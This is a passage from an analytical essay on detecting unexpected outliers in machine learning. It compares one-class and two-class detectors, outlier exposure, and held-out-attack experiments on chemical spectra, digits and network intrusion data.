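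This observation connects the drift view with Glavin and Madden's. A two-class detector that accepts everything on one side of a plane may have to shrink that region when sucrose appears, whereas a detector that accepts only a bounded region around the targets may already reject sucrose and need no update.

### When a new outlier looks like a target

The distinction between real and virtual drift is harder to maintain when the new outliers fall among the targets, as with the faint, noisy spectrum that chlorinated and other samples could both give. Take a region of the measured features where the density of targets is 0.2 and the density of outliers is 0.01. If targets and outliers are equally common overall, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an input from this region is a target:

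P(target | x) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

A new kind of outlier then begins to arrive, and its measurements fall in the same region. It raises the outlier density there to 0.3, while the two classes remain equally common overall:

P(target | x) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the detector should now reject inputs that it was right to accept before. P(y|x) has changed, so by the formula this is real drift, yet nothing has changed its class. Different definitions therefore give different answers:

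| Source | Question that decides the type | New outliers in an empty region | New outliers among the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widmer and Kubat | Has the concept changed in the world? | Virtual | Virtual |
| Gama and colleagues | Has P(y\|x) changed? | Virtual | Real |
| Lesort and colleagues | Has only P(x) changed, or only P(y\|x)? | Virtual | A combination of both |
| Cossu and colleagues | Has the boundary moved among familiar inputs? | Virtual (expansionary) | Real |

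Wang and colleagues classify changes in P(y) and P(x|y) as virtual drift, assuming that they leave P(y|x) unchanged. But by Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) depends on both, so a change in either will usually alter it wherever the classes overlap. Žliobaitė concluded from this dependence that the difference between real and virtual drift is not essential in practice, and she stopped distinguishing them. According to Cossu and colleagues, stream researchers have often agreed, since both kinds of drift require an updated model.

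The difference still matters to an owner who has to decide which examples to keep. Suppose that the owner has 2,000 labelled samples from before the new outlier appeared and 2,000 from afterwards, and that half of each batch are targets. If the region has a size of 1, the densities are simply the shares of each class that fall inside it:

| Training data | Targets in the region | Outliers in the region | Estimated P(target \| x) |
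|---|---|---|---|
| Old batch | 200 | 10 | 0.95 |
| New batch | 200 | 300 | 0.40 |
| Both batches together | 400 | 310 | 0.56 |

A detector trained on both batches would still accept inputs from this region, which is now the wrong decision. Every label in the old batch is correct, but the batch misrepresents how common outliers are there, so adding the new examples to the old ones is not enough. The distribution of targets has not changed, so the owner can estimate the target density from both batches and the outlier density from the new batch alone. This gives 0.4 again but uses twice as many targets. The drawback is that the detector may no longer detect outliers that have stopped arriving but could return.

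Even after an ideal update, the detector still makes errors in this region. If it rejects every input there, it wrongly rejects the 40% that are targets. To do better, it needs another measurement that distinguishes the new outliers from the targets. This case fits Widmer and Kubat's second cause of virtual drift, a missing feature.

Cossu and colleagues use the digits on an electronic display to explain how new inputs can differ from familiar ones. Their example also shows that the same change can be virtual or real drift, depending on what the detector measures. A 7 is a 1 with the top segment also lit. Suppose that a detector has to recognise the digit 1 and has never received a 7. If it receives the state of every segment, a 7 is a new input, and its arrival is virtual drift. If it has no reading for the top segment, a 7 looks exactly like a 1, so the arrival of 7s lowers the probability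 that such an input is a 1, which is real drift.

The dispute is therefore partly about the word "concept". In *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva observed that some authors use it for the class of interest and others for the whole distribution of the problem, and they tried to avoid the term. When Glavin and Madden call a concept static, they mean that things in the world keep their labels. Researchers who define real drift as a change in P(y|x) are referring to the probability of a label given the measured features. A detector's owner needs both ideas, the first to judge whether the old labels can be trusted and the second to judge whether the detector should make different decisions.

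Security papers often call new families of attacks concept drift, although a new attack need not change what counts as an attack. The term is similarly ambiguous for spam. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva write that spammers who find new ways to evade detection alter the definition of "spam" within the current feature space. Wang and colleagues instead treat a spammer's disguise as a possible change in P(x|y), which they class as virtual drift. They reserve changes in P(y|x) for cases where users decide that some category of ordinary mail is now spam.

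## The case for supplying more and broader outlier examples

A third view is that the designer should improve the original outlier examples, which a bounded region around the targets and a later update both leave unchanged. Nobody can list everything that is not a chlorinated solvent, but a detector trained on a thousand varied substances might reject sucrose even if sucrose was not among them. On this view, missing outliers are a shortage of data, and even an imperfect sample can help because training on one kind of outlier may help a detector reject another.

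### Outlier exposure

The best-known version of this idea is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested on images and text. Most of their detectors were classifiers that sorted inputs into several known classes. Anything that belonged to a known class was a target, and the detector rejected an input if its highest class probability was low. Because such classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, outlier exposure trains them to be unsure about a large set of auxiliary outliers, which stand in for the real ones. The classifier minimises

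E_target[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_aux[H(U; f(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class y a high probability f_y(x). The second is an average over the auxiliary outliers x′. It measures how far the classifier's k probabilities are from the uniform distribution U, in which every class has probability 1/k:

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_i(x′)

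With ten classes, predicting 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15, while predicting 10% for every class gives the minimum loss, 2.30. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The auxiliary outliers were easy to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, for detectors of small images, and ImageNet photographs from about 22,000 classes for detectors of larger ones. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They kept the auxiliary data separate from the test outliers, which included textures, scenes, emojis and random noise, and did not use the test outliers to tune λ. The table gives the share of targets that each detector wrongly rejected when its threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers, averaged over the test sets.

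| Targets | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Objects, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes, 365 classes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number detector even improved on emojis, from 11.4% to 0.3%, although its auxiliary outliers were photographs. This is good evidence that what a detector learns from some outliers can help it detect others. But not every test outlier was unexpected in Glavin's sense. Keeping the datasets separate prevents them from sharing images, but a huge collection of web images probably still contains many landscapes and textures like those in the test sets.

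Auxiliary outliers can also differ from the targets in ways unrelated to the task. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the Wikipedia sentences more like the target texts, because otherwise the network could rely on easy cues, which made the detectors weaker. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when the auxiliary outliers come from another dataset, a detector tends to learn the difference between the datasets. If a laboratory borrowed all its extra outlier spectra from someone else's collection, its detector might learn to recognise the other instrument.

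Researchers are still revising the method. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform probabilities suppress the differences between predictions too strongly. It instead softens the classifier's own prediction by dividing the class scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 normally give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. With T = 4 they give 54%, 26% and 20%, so the classifier becomes less confident without having to treat the three classes as equally likely. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's internal features rather than its class scores. It fits one low-dimensional subspace to the targets and another to the auxiliary outliers, then compares how accurately each reconstructs a new input.

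Both changes still require suitable outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that large, varied collections are not always available, as with recordings of faulty machines or translation from less widely spoken languages. It therefore argues that a detector should be able to use however many outliers its designer has.

### Synthetic outliers

A designer without enough real outliers can generate some. The simplest approach is to fill the whole input space with random noise and train a two-class classifier to separate the targets from it. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020), with enough data this recovers the same bounded region that a one-sided method tries to estimate directly. But the amount of noise needed grows very quickly with the number of measurements, and a spectrum has many. If each measurement has ten levels, two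 measurements have 100 combinations and 100 measurements have 10¹⁰⁰.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding noise to real images did not improve detection of new outliers either, because the classifier soon memorised the pattern of the noise. They also tried a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues had adapted this method to produce outliers near the classifier's boundary. With CIFAR-10 as the targets, the generated images raised the area under the curve only from 0.881 to 0.896, and false rejections at the 95% threshold rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Adding real web images then raised the area to 0.972 and reduced false rejections to 11.8%.

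Later methods generate outliers from the network's features. VOS, as described in *Predictive Sample Assignment*, estimates each known class's distribution in feature space and samples from the regions where that class is unlikely. These samples can tighten the boundary, but they come entirely from the target data, so they add no information about what real outliers look like.

Another approach is to blend targets with real outliers. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that takes a weighted average of the two:

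x̃ = λ x_target + (1 − λ) x_outlier

Here λ is the target's share of the blend. Whether a blend is a sensible outlier depends on the task. For example, averaging the spectra of chloroform and toluene gives roughly the spectrum of a real mixture of the two. That mixture is chlorinated, so a device should not learn to reject it.

### Pretrained features

A designer can also start from a network already trained on a large, varied dataset. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. To detect anything that was not a ship, they measured whether an image fitted the words "a photo of a ship" better than "a photo of something". The method needed no training examples of either class.

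Training on examples from the task improved CLIP much more where its pretrained features were poor than where they were already good. On CIFAR-10, with one class as the target and the other nine as outliers, CLIP reached an average area under the curve of 0.985 without this training, compared with 0.961 for a two-class classifier trained from scratch with auxiliary outliers. Further training with targets and auxiliary outliers raised CLIP's score to 0.996. On handwritten digits, the same training raised it from 0.590 to 0.960.

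CLIP's 400 million training images may include the kinds of outlier used in these tests, so the results do not show that it can reject kinds absent from its training data. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, though they cite a check by CLIP's developers in which removing overlapping images reduced performance only slightly on average. Pretraining supplies breadth through the model's features instead of through labelled outliers, so the solvent device could benefit only from a model whose features distinguish substances by their spectra.

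More pretraining does not remove the problem entirely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the features of both targets and outliers to estimate how well those features could separate them at best. Even with features from the largest pretrained model, the classifier had an error of more than 5% when separating ImageNet objects from similar images of other classes.

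### How a labelled outlier can make a detector worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* that adding outliers can do harm, whereas in the cases so far it was at worst useless. They used one class as the target and another as the training outliers, then tested each remaining class separately, which reveals losses that an overall score can hide.

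The experiments used three datasets: small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite images of soil and crops (StatLog), and recordings of radio signals on a mobile network, some containing attacks. They compared six models, two that learned from targets alone and four that also used outliers. Each model had a threshold at which it rejected 5% of targets.

One of the target-only models was Deep SVDD, a one-sided neural network. It learns to place targets close to a fixed centre in its feature space and scores an input by its distance from that centre. Deep SAD is a version that also pushes labelled outliers away from the centre. For clothing, the targets were 6,000 pictures of tops, and the training outliers were 600 pictures of another garment. The table gives the share of each garment that the detectors rejected, averaged over 100 runs. The first column of results is for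 Deep SVDD, and the others are for Deep SAD.

| Garment tested | No training outliers | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
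| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look like tops, and training on them made the detector much better at rejecting pullovers and coats, but the share of boots it rejected fell from 92% to 29%. The average over the eight garments absent from training rose only from 38% to 40%, so someone who looked only at that average would conclude that the shirts had made almost no difference.

Results on the radio data were equally uneven. When the training outliers were a narrowband attack that resembled ordinary traffic, Deep SAD rejected 93% of a second narrowband attack, compared with 2% for Deep SVDD. But rejection of two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. An operator who added examples of the kind of attack the detector was missing would have made it miss about half of the wideband attacks it had been catching.

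Training outliers that differed more from the targets did much less damage. Training on sneakers improved the rejection of other footwear and bags, and Deep SAD's results for the remaining garments barely changed. In one exception, another model rejected 11% of trousers after training on sneakers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

Ye and colleagues suggest that outliers close to the targets force a larger change in the scoring function, which then affects other outliers unevenly. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a detector uses two features, a and b, which vary independently among targets, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It first scores inputs by a² + b², and a threshold of 5.99 rejects 5% of targets. Training then adds outliers that differ from the targets only in a, and the detector learns to score inputs by a² alone. The threshold that rejects 5% of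 targets is now 3.84.

| Outlier | (a, b) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled kind | (2.2, 0) | 4.84, accepted | 4.84, rejected |
| Similar unseen kind | (2.1, 1) | 5.41, accepted | 4.41, rejected |
| Different unseen kind | (0, 3) | 9.00, rejected | 0, accepted |

A real network would seldom discard a feature completely, but because it uses the same weights for all inputs, moving one kind of outlier away from the centre can move another kind closer. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in features that were already fixed. When they kept only the feature directions best suited to detecting one set of outliers, they detected that set better but two others significantly worse.

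The training loss also helps to explain why outliers that resemble normal data have more influence. In the simplest form of the hypersphere classifier, a one-sided model that Ruff and colleagues proposed and Ye and colleagues also tested, an outlier with score s adds −log(1 − e⁻ˢ) to the loss. An outlier near the centre, with a score of 0.1, adds 2.35, while one far away, with a score of 4, adds only 0.02 and so changes the network little during training.

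### Variety and number

Defenders of outlier exposure can reply that Ye and colleagues used too narrow a sample, and that a detector needs varied outliers more than it needs many of them. The clothing experiment partly supports them. When the training outliers were split equally between shirts and sneakers, the average rejection rate over the seven garments absent from training rose from 35% to 66%. Even when only 10% of the training outliers were sneakers and the rest were shirts, the detector rejected 87% of boots and 84% of sandals, compared with 29% and 26% for shirts alone. Its one serious failure was on trousers, which did not closely resemble either kind of training outlier and were rejected only 6% of the time.

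Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of outlier classes for their CIFAR-10 detector. The area under the precision-recall curve, another summary score where higher is better, was 78.5% with 10 auxiliary classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. More classes probably also meant more images, so this test does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of the number of images. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images hardly reduced performance, which is better evidence that number matters less.

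For photographs, surprisingly few outlier examples can be enough. Ruff and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class classifier on one ImageNet class and 64 random photographs, and it outperformed earlier methods that had used tens of thousands. When they varied the number of outlier classes, performance rose with variety, as they expected, but a single class already worked well. For example, a classifier trained to separate cars from beavers was competitive at separating cars from other things in a test that contained no beavers.

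Their explanation is that a photograph contains information at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, so each one shows several ways an outlier can differ from the targets. Performance fell quickly when they blurred the auxiliary photographs to remove fine detail. Handwritten digits have little of this multi-scale structure, and on them the hypersphere classifier outperformed the two-class one however many outlier classes they used. Because the solvent device works with Raman spectra rather than photographs, its designer should not assume that 64 examples would be enough.

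These results also conflict less with those of Ye and colleagues than they seem to, because Ruff and colleagues report scores averaged over all the test outliers. Such an average can stay the same or rise while the detector becomes much worse on one kind of outlier.

### When an added example helps, does nothing or harms

Adding an outlier example to the training data helps a detector most with other outliers that differ from the targets in a similar way. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else that contained only cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the third class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease detectors, accordingly treats an explicit outlier class as "an upper bound of sorts",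 available only when the designer knows the outliers and has labelled them in advance.

Outlier examples help little when they are irrelevant to the task. Liznerski and colleagues used random photographs as outlier examples for a factory inspection dataset, in which the real outliers are small defects in objects such as screws and bottles. Their hypersphere classifier scored about 0.70 and their two-class classifier about 0.66, while a leading method that used pretrained features scored about 0.99. Adding more photographs made almost no difference, because photographs of unrelated objects such as trucks have little in common with images of damaged screws.

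Broad outliers may also fail to help when unseen outliers are very close to the targets. Outlier exposure greatly improved the scene detector of Hendrycks and colleagues on most test sets, but not on photographs of 69 kinds of scene absent from its training classes. In that test, the detector wrongly rejected 87.3% of targets before outlier exposure and 87.5% afterwards.

Added examples are most likely to do harm when they are few or all of one kind. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier to add for each CIFAR-10 class. The hypersphere classifier's average area under the curve was 0.777 with the best outliers and 0.433, which is worse than guessing, with the worst. The worst outliers often had colours similar to the targets. These outliers were chosen as extremes, but the results agree with Ye and colleagues' finding about shirts. For the solvent device, adding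 only non-chlorinated substances whose spectra closely resemble those of the targets would be riskier than adding them along with sugars, salts and oils.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on its own classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found only a small effect on ordinary test images, where the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. But Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. This may be because a classifier trained to be unsure about anything unusual also becomes unsure about unusual images of familiar classes, such as cats.

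Before adding outliers, at the start or after deployment, an owner can check whether they would do harm. The owner keeps some kinds of outlier out of training and compares how often the detector rejects each kind with and without the new examples. Ye and colleagues calculated that the number of validation samples needed for such a comparison grows roughly with 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of outliers among the samples and ε is the acceptable error. Halving either α or ε therefore requires about four times as many samples. Their guarantee also assumes that the validation outliers represent those that will appear in use, and an owner with an under-specified outlier class does not have a representative sample.

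## Experiments that add new kinds of outlier to the test set

To test their argument, Glavin and Madden trained detectors on one set of outliers and measured the error, then measured it again after adding kinds of outlier to the test set that were absent from training. The detectors did not change in between, so any extra mistakes came from the new outliers. Their joint paper covers only solvents. Glavin's thesis repeats the solvent experiment in a different form and adds one on handwritten digits.

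### Handwritten digits

The digits come from Dutch utility maps. There are 200 scans of each digit, and each scan is described by 216 numbers. Glavin used the 2s as targets and the 3s as outliers, trained on 67% of these 400 scans and tested on the rest. He then added 25 scans of each of the eight other digits to the test set, one digit at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. He acknowledged that a two-class method could easily have learned from a few examples of each added digit, but he left them out of the training set to imitate an owner who does not know which outliers will appear.

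He also tested one-sided k-means, which groups the targets into clusters and rejects any sample too far from them. The table gives the error rates.

| Method | No new digits | 100 new digits | 200 new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 0.62% | 14.34% | 19.42% |
| Two-class support vector machine | 1.20% | 13.59% | 17.51% |
| One-sided nearest neighbour | 9.21% | 5.35% | 3.89% |
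| One-sided k-means | 9.48% | 7.05% | 5.20% |

The two-class methods were almost perfect at telling 2s from 3s, but once the test set held 75 new digits they made more errors than either one-sided method. (Glavin's discussion attributes each of the two-class increases to the wrong method, but his table is clear.)

### Two versions of the solvent experiment

For the solvents, the new outliers were ordinary laboratory chemicals such as sucrose, sorbitol, table salt, acetic acid and quinine. None was chlorinated or included among the 25 solvents in the main collection.

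The paper and the thesis differ too much for their figures to be mixed. In the paper, Glavin and Madden added 48 spectra to the test set, chose each method's settings from a short list, and averaged the results over ten runs. The error rate of the two-class support vector machine rose from 4.67% to 38.24%, and that of two-class nearest neighbour rose from 6.49% to 35.36%. The error rate of one-sided nearest neighbour barely changed, from 10.90% to 11.04%.

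In the thesis, Glavin added 50 spectra to the test set, fixed the settings in advance and averaged the results over 100 runs. He also measured straight-line distance between spectra instead of cosine similarity. Error rose from 5.65% to 27.86% for the two-class support vector machine and from 7.48% to 25.35% for two-class nearest neighbour. It fell from 9.47% to 6.88% for one-sided nearest neighbour and from 25.17% to 15.65% for one-sided k-means.

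A detector's error rate can fall when the test gets harder because the rate combines old and new test examples. It therefore doesn't directly measure how many new outliers the detector accepted, but that number can be estimated.

### From error rates to false acceptances

Suppose the original test set has N examples and the error rate on it is e₀. After M new outliers are in the test set, the error rate is e₁. The detector still makes the same mistakes on the original examples, so all the additional mistakes are false acceptances of new outliers. The share of new outliers that it accepts is therefore

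a = [e₁(N + M) − e₀N] / M

The test set is a third of the 230 spectra, or 76, and the thesis adds 50 new outliers to it. Before the addition, one-sided nearest neighbour misclassified 9.47% of the 76 spectra, or 7.2 on average. Afterwards it misclassified 6.88% of 126, or 8.7. It therefore accepted about 1.5 of the 50 new outliers, or 3%. The error rate fell because the new outliers added many test examples but few mistakes.

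The same calculation for the thesis's two-class support vector machine gives 35.1 − 4.3 = 30.8 false acceptances, or 62%. However, this figure does not fit the balanced error rates that Glavin also reports. With all 50 outliers added, the plain and balanced error rates of this method are both 27.86%, and those of two-class nearest neighbour are both 25.35%. The two rates would match if the test set held equal numbers of targets and outliers. A third of the collection plus the 50 added outliers gives about 51 targets and 75 outliers, whereas two thirds plus the 50 gives about 103 and 101. The two-class tests in the thesis therefore seem to have used two thirds of the spectra for testing, the reverse of the stated split. On that basis, the two-class support vector machine made 8.7 mistakes before the addition and 56.8 after it, so it accepted about 48 of the 50 new outliers. The balanced error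 rates now give nearly the same answer, so about 95% is a better estimate than 62%.

The paper's figures are consistent with the stated split. If there had been twice as many test spectra, the figures would imply that its two-class support vector machine accepted more new outliers than there were. The next table gives the formula's results for both versions, and all values in its last column are approximate.

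| Version | Method | Error before | Error after | New outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Two-class nearest neighbour | 6.49% | 35.36% | 81% |
| Paper | Two-class support vector machine | 4.67% | 38.24% | 91% |
| Paper | One-sided nearest neighbour | 10.90% | 11.04% | 11% |
| Thesis | Two-class nearest neighbour | 7.48% | 25.35% | 80% |
| Thesis | Two-class support vector machine | 5.65% | 27.86% | 95% |
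| Thesis | One-sided nearest neighbour | 9.47% | 6.88% | 3% |
| Thesis | One-sided k-means | 25.17% | 15.65% | 1% |
| Thesis | One-sided support vector machine | 19.18% | 49.84% | 96% |

For the two-class methods, the two versions differ much less in false acceptances than in error rates. A two-class detector, trained to separate chlorinated solvents from other solvents, labelled most sugars and salts as chlorinated.

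On the digits, the same calculation gives about 45% for two-class nearest neighbour, 39% for the two-class support vector machine and less than 1% for one-sided nearest neighbour. (The two-class digit results are also consistent with a test set of two thirds.) Two-class nearest neighbour accepted between about 28% and 64% of the examples of each digit, which is not far from chance.

The formula also implies that an error rate falls when the detector accepts a smaller share of the new outliers than its previous error rate. One-sided k-means had an error rate of 25.17% on the original solvents, so it would have appeared to improve even if it had accepted a fifth of the new outliers. In the paper, one-sided nearest neighbour accepted about 11% of the new outliers and already had an error rate of 10.90%, so its error rate hardly changed.

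### The one-sided method that failed

The last row of the table is the main evidence against always preferring one-sided methods. The one-sided support vector machine accepted about 96% of the new outliers, as many as its two-class counterpart. Glavin called these results disappointing and left the method out of the graphs comparing the algorithms, citing its poor overall performance. Someone who looked only at those graphs would conclude that every one-sided method had resisted the new outliers.

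He suggested that the settings may have been wrong, since he did not search for good ones and this method is sensitive to them. He also suggested that the program might contain a mistake, that the data might be unsuitable, or that the method might share the weakness of two-class methods. He left the question for future work.

The design alone should not have caused the failure. A one-sided support vector machine with a flat boundary does accept everything on one side, but Glavin's version used a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two spectra x and y as

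K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the value he used, two spectra have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A sample far from every target has almost no similarity to any of them, so the method should reject it. If σ is large compared with the typical distance between spectra, almost everything counts as similar and the accepted region becomes very wide.

However, a wide kernel would normally accept the nearest outliers first, and this detector did the opposite. Its plain and balanced error rates imply that it accepted about 43% of the familiar non-chlorinated solvents but 96% of the sugars, salts and acids. One-sided nearest neighbour, using the same kind of distance, rejected the new chemicals more easily than the solvents. Bad settings may therefore not be enough to explain the result, and a programming mistake remains possible. Either way, an owner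 who chose a one-sided method on principle without testing it could have ended up with a detector that accepted nearly all the new chemicals.

### Limits of the solvent results

The new outliers were probably easy for a method that measures distance from the targets. Glavin attributes the falling error rates to this, because unexpected outliers differ greatly from the targets, while familiar outliers can be quite similar to them. The plain and balanced error rates support his explanation. In the thesis, one-sided nearest neighbour accepted about 12% of the familiar non-chlorinated solvents but only 3% of the new chemicals. For one-sided k-means, the figures were about 46% and 1%. If the new outliers had been unfamiliar solvents instead of sugars and salts, k-means might have accepted nearly half of them.

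The detectors also differed in strictness. In the thesis, one-sided nearest neighbour rejected about 8% of the chlorinated samples, while the two-class support vector machine rejected about 1%. On the digits, one-sided nearest neighbour rejected roughly 15% of genuine 2s. A detector that rejects more of everything will also reject more new outliers, so part of the nearest-neighbour method's advantage may come from a stricter threshold. Glavin and Madden say they were studying how each method changed, not which was best, so their results should not be read as a ranking.

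Averaging over many runs does not make up for the small number of new chemicals. The same 48 or 50 spectra appear every time, so the results do not show how the detectors would treat 50 others.

Even with the same new chemicals, the outcome depended on the target. Glavin and Madden also trained detectors to recognise individual chlorinated solvents. When the target was dichloromethane, the error rate of the two-class support vector machine rose only from 8.70% to 11.68%, which implies that it accepted about 16% of the new outliers instead of 91%. One-sided nearest neighbour accepted about 4%. With trichloroethane as the target, these shares were about 60% and 21%. A two-class method can therefore do well when its boundary happens to fall in the right place, and a one-sided method can still let through a fifth of what it has never seen. (The thesis has results for the same solvents, but two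 columns of its one-sided tables are identical although they describe different solvents and different measures, so at least one is probably a copying mistake.)

### Holding out whole families of attack

Recent tests on computer networks are much larger and include outliers that resemble the target class. A network intrusion detector has to separate attacks from ordinary traffic using a summary of each connection, called a flow. Ordinary traffic is the well-covered class, so a missed attack is a false acceptance.

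*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses a corrected version of a standard dataset, with about 1.7 million distinct flows. Zaro retrained each detector six times, leaving out one family of attacks each time, then tested it on that family. Zaro set each detector's threshold to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary traffic, which removes the difference in strictness that complicates the solvent results.

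Four of the detectors learned from both ordinary traffic and the remaining attacks: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones; and two neural networks. For comparison, Zaro tested two one-sided detectors that learned from ordinary traffic alone. The isolation forest scores a flow by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, and the autoencoder scores a flow by how badly it reconstructs the flow after compressing it.

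The next table gives the share of each held-out family that the detectors caught, averaged over five runs. A denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic, and a distributed one does so from many machines at once. A port scan looks for open services, and a brute-force attack guesses passwords.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural networks | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
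|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 6–7% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Brute force | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 23–26% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

When no family was missing from training, the four two-class detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. They caught fewer attacks from new families, which is consistent with Glavin and Madden's warning about two-class methods. But the one-sided detectors did even worse on average, and one of them beat the random forest only on port scans. The random forest was the best detector of unknown attacks in Zaro's tests. *A Hierarchical IDS for Zero-Day Attack Detection in Internet of Medical Things* (2025) states the opposite view, which is common, that classifiers such as random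 forests fail on unknown attacks because they need training on each type, and it recommends one-class classifiers instead.

Zaro attributes the poor one-sided results to the variety of ordinary traffic, which includes a long tail of odd but harmless flows. To stay within the 1% false-alarm limit, a one-sided detector can flag only flows that are stranger than 99% of ordinary ones. The two detectors had areas under the curve of 0.88 and 0.90, but a high area doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch attacks at that limit. If every attack were stranger than exactly 95% of ordinary flows, the area would be 0.95, yet the detector would catch none of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the solvent experiment, by comparison, the one-sided rule could reject 8% of targets.

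Detection rates could also vary widely between runs that differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. The random forest caught 81–85% of unseen port scans in two runs and 23–26% in the other three. Zaro therefore recommends reporting each run as well as the average. Results for the two smallest families, with 32 and 221 test flows, varied so much that Zaro drew no conclusions from them separately.

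On a second, independently recorded dataset, the random forest caught 83.3% of held-out attacks, XGBoost 71.0% and a neural network 28.5%. The methods ranked in the same order as on the first dataset, but XGBoost did far better, so we should not assume that a method's average will hold on other datasets.

### Why the better method changes with the outlier

All the two-class detectors caught distributed denial-of-service attacks without having trained on any. Zaro's likely explanation is that ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which produce similar traffic, were still in the training data. The one-sided detectors, which did not train on ordinary denial-of-service attacks, caught almost none of the distributed ones.

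An experiment with two held-out attacks shows that the ranking can reverse completely. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) compared a standard two-class neural network with seven detectors trained only on ordinary traffic. The held-out attacks were Heartbleed, which exploits a bug in encryption software to read a server's memory, and SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form. The figures are areas under the curve.

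| Detector | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class neural network | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| Seven one-sided detectors | 0.96–1.00 | 0.69–0.88 |

A score of 0.07 is much worse than guessing, and it means the two-class network ranked Heartbleed as less suspicious than almost all ordinary traffic. The one-sided detectors scored it as very unusual. On SQL injection, the one-sided detectors were mediocre and the two-class network was nearly perfect, probably because its training data included two other kinds of web attack. Anyone who tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Heartbleed is also very rare in such data, and Zaro excluded it because only 11 flows remained after cleaning.

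Wilkie and colleagues also built a detector that combines the two approaches. It trains on ordinary traffic and known attacks, pulling ordinary flows together in its feature space and pushing the attacks away. It then scores a new flow only by its distance from the centre of the ordinary ones, so it does not learn a general description of attacks. The detector scored 0.996 on Heartbleed and 0.998 on SQL injection. To catch 95% of each attack, it would raise false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary traffic, whereas the one-sided detectors would raise them on 22–66% to catch the same share of SQL injection. These results show that training on known outliers does not always make a detector bad at finding unknown ones, but two held-out attacks are too few to establish that the method works generally.

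The number of known outlier classes also seems to matter. In *Discriminating Against New Classes*, Hempstalk and Frank (2008) studied a system that has to recognise a target and reject an "attacker" from a class absent from its training data. They adapted cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so that the attacker's class was always new. They compared one-sided and two-class versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and found that the two-class version became preferable once enough non-target classes were available for training. The digit experiment had only one outlier class, the 3s, which is the least favourable situation for a two-class method.

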